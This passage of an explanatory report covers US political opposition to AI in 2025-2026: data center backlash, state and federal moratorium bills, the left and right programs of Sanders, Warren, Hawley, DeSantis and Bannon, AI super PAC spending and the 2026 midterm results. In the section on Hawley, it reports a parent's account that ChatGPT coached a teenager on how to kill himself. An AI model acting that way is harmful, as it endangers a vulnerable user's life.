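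Some voters also associate data centers with a lack of control over AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, about a fifth of voters preferred a ban on local data centers only when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules. AI rules would do nothing about noise, water or bills, so these voters seem to object at least partly to unregulated AI.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people what one-time tax rebate would make them support a data center in their community. Most answers fell between $10,000 and $100,000, while 22% of those who didn't already support one would accept only a rebate of more than $1 million. Even $10,000 would cover an extra $8 a month for over a century, so people want compensation for much more than their bills. Some would probably settle for less in a real negotiation, though, since respondents lose nothing by naming a high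 figure in a survey.

Distrust of the owners is harder to measure because few polls on data centers include questions about it, but it does come up when residents explain their views. A conservative government worker from near Leesburg, Virginia, told Halper and colleagues that "money and greed" were behind the boom, and a retired liberal in Charlottesville complained about companies making money at Virginians' expense. A survey could test how much this matters by describing the same data center to everyone but varying whether the owner was Meta, a local hospital or a public university. If opposition were the same in all three cases, the owner would hardly matter.

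### How governments and companies responded

Most of the early resistance was local. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 48 data center projects that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025 and at least 75 in the first three months of 2026. These counts include delayed projects that may still be built, so they overstate how much construction the protests stopped. Some of the canceled projects were very large. In spring 2026, Prince William County in Virginia gave up its legal fight for a 1,700-acre campus of up to 37 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield.

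Maine came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium on new data centers. In April its legislature passed a bill to ban those of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, according to The Maine Monitor. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In her veto letter, Mills (2026) wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay, which the town and the county commissioners wanted. The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the necessary two thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills did sign a separate law that denies data centers certain business tax incentives (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*).

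By June, New York's legislature had also passed a one-year moratorium, and Governor Kathy Hochul would not say whether she would sign it. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium.

More states tried to make data centers pay. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued special terms for large users, such as long contracts or minimum bills. A minimum bill makes a data center pay for much of the power it reserved even if it uses less, so other customers don't have to cover the cost of idle equipment. Virginia introduced an energy tax on data centers that should raise about $600 million a year, less than a third of what their tax breaks cost the state.

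Such terms can protect households from the cost of new lines, but they don't stop a data center from raising the price of capacity. If PJM needs costlier power plants to serve a data center, everybody pays the higher price, even when the data center pays its own bill in full.

The same problem weakens the pledge that seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, made with the White House on March 4, 2026, to protect households from price increases caused by data centers. The companies promised to pay for all the new power plants and power lines they need, and to sign long contracts so that households wouldn't pay if a project failed. The pledge isn't binding, and Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep it under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to arrange their own power or buy it in a separate auction, so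 that their demand doesn't affect the price for everyone else.

In January the White House and the governors of PJM's states had already called for something similar. Their statement, quoted in PJM (2026), said that suppliers of new data centers that hadn't arranged their own capacity should pay for an emergency purchase of it. PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30 but postponed the auction because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had approved only part of the plan. The commission's main concern was who would pay, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

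## What do opponents of AI on the American left and right want?

On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon shared a stage in Washington to demand more human control over AI. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, is the best-known socialist in American politics. Bannon advised President Trump in his first term and hosts the podcast *War Room*. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders also calls the owners of technology companies oligarchs.

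Sanders and Bannon agreed much less about what to do. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology altogether. Other opponents of AI in the two parties also blame many of the same people but want different things from the government.

### Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez: share the wealth, or stop building

Sanders's case starts with jobs. In October 2025 he released *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, which warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. To get that number, the staff asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. They then used the predictions to estimate job losses, including 89% of fast-food and counter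 jobs and 47% of truck-driving jobs.

That would be more than half of all jobs in the country. It works out to about 830,000 a month for a decade, roughly 75 times the net monthly loss that Goldman Sachs estimated in June 2026. The method also assumes too much, because a machine that can do a task may still be too expensive, illegal or unwelcome. ChatGPT predicted, for example, that 40% of registered nurses would lose their jobs. Sanders's staff admit that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call the estimate one potential future.

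The report's argument about wealth doesn't depend on that estimate. Since 1973, the staff write, productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, but the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. They expect owners to keep the gains from AI too unless the law makes them share. Their remedies include:

- a 32-hour week with no loss of pay
- at least 20% of the stock of large corporations for their workers
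- at least 45% of the seats on those corporations' boards for directors whom workers elect
- a "robot tax" on large corporations, to help workers harmed by AI

Apart from the robot tax, these ideas have little to do with AI. People could support a shorter week even if they think the 100 million figure is absurd, and those who believe the figure might doubt that a shorter week would be enough.

Sanders became more ambitious in 2026. Besides the bill to put half of AI companies' stock in a public fund, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed a national moratorium on data centers in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading any data center that develops or runs AI at scale. It would also cover other centers above 20 megawatts if they have the dense power supply or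 liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that guarantee:

- federal approval of AI products before their release
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and a share of the companies' wealth for the public
- data centers that don't raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or take subsidies, and that create union jobs
- the right of affected communities to approve or reject each data center

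Taken literally, these conditions would be almost impossible to meet, since even a data center that covers its own costs can raise other people's bills. But Congress could end the moratorium whenever it had the votes, so the list is better understood as a starting position for negotiations. A smaller provision that might last longer would require the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each center's water, power, noise, wages and agreements with local governments, which nondisclosure agreements now often hide.

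The bill's findings rely heavily on warnings from AI leaders. They quote Elon Musk (whose net worth they give as $826.6 billion), Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman on the dangers of AI or the need to control it. Some of these quotations support the bill less than they seem to. Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei set a similar condition for slowing down, but the moratorium would stop American construction without waiting for other countries.

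On September 23, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled a bill to restrict AI itself, not only data centers. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The ban covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. AI already outperforms people at many mental tasks, so regulators would have to decide how far a system must exceed human ability to be banned. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

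### Warren: break up the companies

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, is more worried about the companies' size than about how fast AI is improving. In a 2024 speech, she called for breaking up the technology giants, stopping them from owning several stages of the same supply chain, and making their products work with competitors' products (Senator Warren's office, 2024). In December 2026 she suggested breaking up Nvidia after reports of illegal chip sales to China, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big and Too Powerful'* (2026).

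She also fears that the public will bear the losses from the companies' mistakes. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026) quotes her comparing the debt behind the AI boom with the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis: "I know a bubble when I see one." Sanders mostly fears what will happen if AI works, but if Warren is right, people could lose their savings or jobs because it disappoints investors.

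Warren is a leading supporter of taxing the industry, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists progressive proposals ranging from a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to a tax on the energy data centers use. In July, Warren accused AI companies of using trade deals to settle regulatory disputes away from public scrutiny (Stanciuc, *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*, 2026).

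Her program could conflict with Sanders's. Breaking up a dominant company should create more competitors, and competition is one of the main reasons AI developers give for not slowing down. Unless safety rules covered all of the new companies, a successful antitrust campaign might make AI advance faster.

### Hawley: protect work, faith and children

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the fullest conservative case against AI at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He said that greed didn't explain the "religious fervor" of AI's promoters, and that many of them believe in transhumanism, the idea that technology should let people overcome the limits of the human body, including death. He argued that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He objected to transhumanism on religious grounds, because people are "creatures, not deities",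 and on democratic grounds, because only an elite would ever be able to overcome those limits.

Hawley's economic proposals were stricter than most of Sanders's. He wanted to reserve most jobs for humans, and said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatments. His rule would ban self-driving trucks, while a robot tax would only make them more expensive. He also predicted that self-driving vehicles would put America's truckers out of work "near instantly", a larger and faster loss than the 47% in ten years that ChatGPT predicted.

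Hawley's more conventional proposals in the speech included federal inspection of the most advanced AI systems, public reports whenever a company replaces a worker with a machine, and a right for people to sue companies that use their data. He called protecting children the "lodestar" of AI policy.

By June 2026, Hawley put more of the blame on money, writing in *Hawley Op-Ed* (2026) that in AI companies "profit reigns supreme". He described a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT, according to his parents, coached him on how to do it. Hawley also rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because "Work is about dignity, not just dollars." Jacobs's survey suggests this is true of some workers but not most, at least if the income matches their salary.

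Hawley's example of local control is Festus, a Missouri city of about 14,000 people. Its council approved a $6 billion data center after residents had questioned council members for hours about energy bills, land values and water. A few weeks later voters removed every member who was up for reelection. Hawley wants the law to make the companies supply their own power and protect residential rates and local water.

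Opponents can lawfully fight a data center through public meetings and elections. In 2026, people also attacked the homes of Sam Altman and an Indianapolis councilman. Those attacks were crimes and are not part of the programs described here, which would all work through laws, courts or government agencies. Opposing a data center in a poll also doesn't suggest that someone approves of violence.

### DeSantis and Bannon: states and the president

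Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has a narrower plan. His AI "bill of rights" would require parental consent before a minor could open an account with a companion chatbot, and would let parents see the conversations, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*. FOX 13's *Florida AI legislation update* adds that companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and that DeSantis wanted to protect the power grid from very large data centers. None of these measures would stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

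Bannon thinks AI leaders are incompetent as well as greedy. In November 2025 he mocked them as "boy geniuses" who knew nothing outside a narrow area of technology, and said "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything" (transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have AI systems vetted before release. Sanders's moratorium bill would require much the same vetting.

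The table compares the programs. Its entry on Hawley and China refers to his January 2025 bill to separate American AI development from China's.

| | Who is to blame | What is under threat | Main remedies | Who should decide | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Billionaire owners and large employers | Jobs, pay, electricity bills, human control of AI | Halt data centers, share the wealth | Congress, workers and local communities | Sanders wants a treaty; their bill bars chip exports to countries without similar laws |
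| Warren | Dominant companies | Competition, financial stability | Breakups, taxes | Congress, antitrust agencies and courts | Keep advanced chips out |
| Hawley | "Tech barons" | Work, family, faith, self-government | Reserve jobs for humans, protect children, allow lawsuits | Congress, states and courts | Separate the two countries' AI industries |
| DeSantis | Technology companies | Children, privacy, the power grid | Parental consent, disclosure, limits on data centers | States and parents | Ban Chinese AI tools in state offices |
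| Bannon | "Oligarchs" | Jobs, citizens' independence | Vet AI before release | The president | Cut off all AI technology |

### Where the same words mean different things

Sanders and Hawley both sound populist in Mudde's sense, but they disagree about the elite's motives, and the right remedy depends on those motives. If AI leaders are mainly greedy, giving workers stock and board seats would partly solve the problem. If they want to replace humanity, giving workers 20% of the stock would only make them part-owners of a company that is still trying to do so. Sanders wants workers on company boards. Hawley told conservatives at a 2026 gala held by American Compass, a populist think tank, that Republicans must choose between being the party of "the boardroom" and of "the covenant", by which he meant a moral bond among Americans under God.

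Both men also accept an AI leader's word when it supports their case. Sanders's report and moratorium bill cite Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Hawley used the same forecast without naming him. Amodei may be right, but people who distrust the industry add no independent evidence for his prediction by repeating it.

They differ most on who should hold power. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon prefers an executive order because legislation would take too long. Bannon's plan depends on persuading Trump, who has resisted oversight. In September, Trump wrote that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers*). A president could also revoke the order at any time.

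Hawley wants federal inspectors but warns that "a country governed by experts is not a republic." Inspecting advanced AI requires experts, so he would need a way to make them answer to voters. Many Americans don't share his suspicion of experts, judging by Navigator Research's poll.

On China, the left and right have opposite aims that could briefly produce the same policy. The moratorium bill would ban exports of chips and other AI hardware to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and data centers. Probably no country has laws that strict, so Britain and Japan would lose access along with China. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Sanders's office, says the ban is meant to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build a dangerous AI. Bannon, who wants a chip embargo on China so that America stays ahead, would get one, but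 Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would lift it as soon as China adopted similar protections.

### The case for building

The Trump administration's main argument is that the US is in a race. Axios describes the prevailing view in the White House as being that America will win by keeping regulation light and overriding most state AI laws. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The country with the most computing power will probably have the best AI.
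2. The best AI will bring large military and economic advantages.
3. China will keep building whatever the US does.
4. An American halt would therefore give those advantages to China.

Sanders's proposals deal with the third step through a treaty and an export ban. The treaty would work if China signed it and each country could check that the other was complying, but a moratorium that started before the treaty would give away much of America's bargaining power. The export ban would slow China only as long as it couldn't smuggle chips or make enough of its own, and it would encourage allies to find another supplier. This is a serious weakness in the moratorium bill, and its sponsors have not shown how they would fix it.

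The argument is much weaker against other proposals. Requiring a parent's consent for a chatbot account, or making a data center pay for its own power lines, would barely affect which country has the best AI. The administration has also applied the argument inconsistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, while Warren and other members of the Senate Banking Committee have pushed for a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

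Supporters of a single federal standard also reasonably complain that a company selling one product nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that the worst outcome would be for "far-left California" to control AI regulation (quoted in Political Bytes, 2026). But Congress has passed few AI rules, so for now overriding state laws would often leave no rule at all.

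Economic growth is another concern, because a national moratorium would immediately put many construction workers out of a job to prevent losses that are still mostly forecasts. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors rapid economic growth, dismissed Hawley's 2025 speech as pessimism that treats AI as mostly a transhumanist plot. The American Conservative called transhumanism a "fringe notion" that conservatives had mistaken for their main enemy. That criticism seems fair about motives, since ordinary commercial ambition explains most of what AI companies do, but it doesn't answer Hawley's point that a few companies could become too powerful, whatever their leaders believe.

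Some Democrats want data centers too. Governor Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium for the sake of one project, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in data centers in his state.

### Is there a left-right coalition?

Votes and joint bills are a better test of agreement between left and right than joint appearances, because supporting a bill commits a politician to particular rules. The table lists the main cases.

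| Measure | Supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill | Nearly the whole Senate | Passed 99 to 1, July 2025 |
| GUARD Act on chatbots and children | Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal | Passed a Senate committee 22 to 0, April 2026 |
| Mandatory federal survey of data centers' energy use | Warren and Hawley | Agency announced plans for it, April 2026 |
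| Florida's AI bill of rights | DeSantis and state senators of both parties | Passed the state Senate 37 to 1, April 2026; no House vote |
| National data center moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and nine other House Democrats | Not passed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Not passed |

The Senate's 99-to-1 vote to remove the ban on state AI laws makes senators look more united than they were. Hawley says the ban was "nearly adopted", and even Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Senators who want strict AI laws could also have voted the same way as senators who only want states to decide.

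Hawley has worked with Democrats on several other bills:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing.
- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, also with Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that use their data or creative work without consent.
- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, with Mark Warner of Virginia, would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI.
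- The AI LEAD Act, with Dick Durbin of Illinois, would let people sue over harmful AI systems as they can over other defective products.

These joint proposals include a substantial testing bill, but Blumenthal, Warner and Durbin are mainstream Democrats. Hawley's partnerships on AI legislation mostly connect the populist right to the center-left rather than to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

The survey of data centers is a small but concrete success. Warren and Hawley wrote to the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, in March 2026. Less than three weeks later, Warren's office announced in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that the agency would conduct a mandatory survey for the first time. The senators want the data partly to check whether technology companies keep their promise to pay their share of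 utility costs. The agency could do this without a vote in Congress, which helped.

Bills that need a vote have had more trouble. In June, Hawley complained that companies were pressing the Senate not to vote on the GUARD Act despite its unanimous support in committee. In Florida, where Republicans control both chambers, the state Senate passed DeSantis's plan twice. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, refused to take it up in the April special session because nobody had filed related bills beforehand, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (2026). WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill* reported that he also thought AI policy belonged at the federal level, which is the White House's position. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) described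 the bill as already dead in the House on the day of the Senate's 37-to-1 vote, so some senators may have voted yes because their votes no longer mattered.

The moratorium has no Republican sponsors and few Democratic ones. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Ocasio-Cortez's office, lists nine cosponsors, so fewer than one in twenty House Democrats had sponsored the bill when she introduced it in June.

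Left and right have so far cooperated on protecting children, collecting information, testing AI, allowing lawsuits and keeping state laws, but not on redistributing the industry's wealth or stopping construction. A conservative can support the joint measures without accepting Sanders's view of who should own the economy. Mildness alone doesn't explain the cooperation, because criminal penalties and federal testing could cost companies a lot.

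Cooperation also carries political risks. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and two union leaders of joining with the "fascist right" by appearing at the September conference with Bannon and Amy Kremer, an organizer of the Trump rally on January 6, 2021. Republicans who want strict rules have to oppose their own president. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* noted that on the day Hawley gave his speech against transhumanism, Trump was sitting next to Mark Zuckerberg down the street.

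## Did opposition to AI change the 2026 US elections?

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026, and on the same day voters in ten states approved almost every local measure against data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. The local votes leave little doubt that people will vote against data centers when they can. It is much harder to show that opposition to AI caused any Republican to lose a seat, because the whole party lost ground.

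### Who spent the money, and for what

Most of the AI industry's campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two rival networks did most of the spending.

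| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic (through a related nonprofit), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
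| Spending by each side, late June | $22 million | nearly $28 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Brockman is the president of OpenAI. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and had raised $50.8 million by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). It had raised more than $75 million by June 2026, according to WYSU (2026). The June spending figures, from Fortune (2026), show that the side asking for stricter rules had no less money than its opponents, at least in the primaries.

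Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. But if the donation pays for the nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit can still save more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

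Brockman's donations to a network that opposes stricter rules are hard to reconcile with the memo he and Altman published in November calling for shared limits on AI. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may want federal rather than state limits, which would fit Leading the Future's program.

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total is lower, at $21.3 million, but that is still over two fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries nationwide. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI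 safety, so Leading the Future got another critic in Congress.

After that race the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

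### How the candidates did

Success rates make super PACs look more powerful than they are, because a super PAC can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting results or votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

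The competitive races are therefore more informative. The table lists the ones where AI groups spent money, based on the race-by-race results in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group outside the two main networks. Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back favor more AI regulation.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
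| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's super PACs | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (D) |
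| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), mainly from Alliance for a Better Future | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from You Can Push Back | Manny Rutinel (D) |
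| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |

A candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the AI money does. Democrats won eight of the nine races. The network that wants stricter rules backed Marques, one of the Republicans who lost. In the closest races nationwide, most Republicans backed by either camp lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's.

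Totals that combine AI and cryptocurrency spending are a poor guide here. White's figure of $250 million covers both industries, and $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race.

### South Carolina: "Data Center Darline"

The AI industry spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts it at $4.5 million, while White's count is somewhat lower. Her Democratic opponent, the physician Annie Andrews, ran ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as the president's puppet, who cared more about his data centers than about lowering the cost of living. Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024.

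The ads combined at least three complaints, about data centers, Trump and prices, and any one of them could have led voters to choose Andrews. The industry's money may have hurt Graham, since it gave Andrews evidence for the attack, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the complaints.

The Republican senator in Kansas also lost, although Trump carried the state by about 16 points in 2024 and AI groups spent only $81,000 there. A Republican could therefore lose a safe-looking seat in 2026 without millions of dollars from the AI industry, which makes it less likely that AI money was the main reason for Graham's defeat. The comparison is rough, because the candidates were different and data centers may have come up in Kansas too.

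### The ballot measures

Local measures are the clearest evidence from the election because voters were deciding only about data centers. On November 5, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 of these measures and reported that the side opposed to data centers had won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

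Other counts differ slightly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) found two exceptions among the 41. Five days later, *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), written for the progressive outlet More Perfect Union, reported that 44 of 47 had passed. It also says that all but one had passed and that officials were still counting eight, so its figures are inconsistent. There is no official national total because towns and counties ran the votes separately. By any of these counts, opponents of data centers won 94% to 98% of the time.

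The measures varied a good deal. Ohio had 21 and already had 125 local moratoriums, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, so officials may ignore them.

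Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on these measures, 77% of them for restrictions. If turnout was about the same as in the 2022 midterms, only around one voter in 400 voted on one, and those voters lived in places where somebody had cared enough to put the question on the ballot. But 77% isn't far above the 71% who told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their area, which suggests that these communities were fairly typical and that people meant what they told pollsters.

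### Governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. All three states have many data centers, and the winners' platforms included tough positions on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

The most surprising result was in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa, a state representative, beat Governor Greg Abbott and became the first Democrat to win the office since Ann Richards in 1990. Hinojosa had promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approving and building data centers. Slade and colleagues report that Elon Musk spent $224 million on Texas elections, nearly three times what all the AI super PACs spent nationwide, and that both candidates he preferred lost.

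By November, however, Abbott had also moved to limit data centers, so Texans weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of them. He had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development", but over the summer he tried to restrict data centers in rural areas and take away their tax incentives. He later paused new connections to the power grid until the state finished an audit.

Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* describes politicians of both parties turning against data centers in August. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania who had welcomed Amazon's investment, imposed new limits on data centers after his Republican opponent accused him of courting developers. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, a Trump ally, ran ads against "data center David Crowley", a Democrat. Chuck Gray won a Republican primary for Congress in Wyoming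 after calling for a federal ban. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers in July.

These reversals may be the strongest sign that opposition to AI mattered in 2026. Politicians changed their policies before anyone had voted, and some of the new rules would have stayed in place whoever won. But when both candidates oppose data centers, voters have less reason to prefer one of them on that issue.

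### Why the Newsweek scorecard proves little

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters, and concluded that the strongest supporters of rapid AI growth were the most likely to lose.

That conclusion depends on the share of boosters among Republicans who *won*, which Newsweek left out. Suppose, for simplicity, that 200 House Republicans ran for reelection and 15 lost. The table shows two possibilities for the other 185.

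| Boosters among the 185 winners | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (86%) | 13 of 173, or 7.5% | 2 of 27, or 7.4% |
| 93 (50%) | 13 of 106, or 12% | 2 of 94, or 2% |

Newsweek's 87% is consistent with both cases, even though boosters were no more likely to lose than anyone else in the first and nearly six times as likely in the second. Newsweek also reports that Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centers, which it labels "Lean Booster", so the first case could well be close to the truth.

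Even the second case wouldn't prove that AI was the reason, because many of the 13 held closely divided districts. Gabe Evans, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan had narrowly taken their seats from Democrats in 2024, and Mariannette Miller-Meeks had kept hers by fewer than 1,000 votes. In a bad year for Republicans, members like these were likely to lose whatever their views on AI.

The Senate figure is even weaker. Newsweek says that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. The 60% apparently includes Graham, whom Newsweek added because of the donations she received rather than her score.

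Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centers, 17 of whom took a seat from Republicans. They don't report how many candidates who supported a moratorium lost, or how many Democrats took seats from Republicans without supporting one, so these counts don't show whether the position helped candidates win.

### What voters said mattered to them

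More than half of voters said in exit polls that data centers were a major factor in their choice, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason cites a similar result from NBC. The two results are probably not independent, because the television networks have long shared their exit polls.

By contrast, only 3% of voters in an October NBC poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Most of this gap comes from the difference in the questions, since a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important.

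The 3% gives a rough idea of how far the issue alone could have moved an election. If a third of those voters would otherwise have voted Republican but voted Democratic because of data centers, 1% of the electorate would have switched. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the margin would change by two points. That could decide a very close House race, but it would not explain a Democratic victory in South Carolina or Kansas.

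Reason objects that the 3% is too narrow a measure. The most common answer in the same poll was the cost of living, and many people blame data centers for their electricity bills, so a voter who named prices could have been thinking partly of data centers. The objection is fair, but nobody can say how much of the anger about prices was due to AI, since voters were paying more for many other things too.

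The exit polls also show that opposing data centers often didn't change a person's vote. CBS found that most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans. Opposition could have affected the result only through people who switched parties or stayed home because of data centers, and the exit polls can't identify those people.

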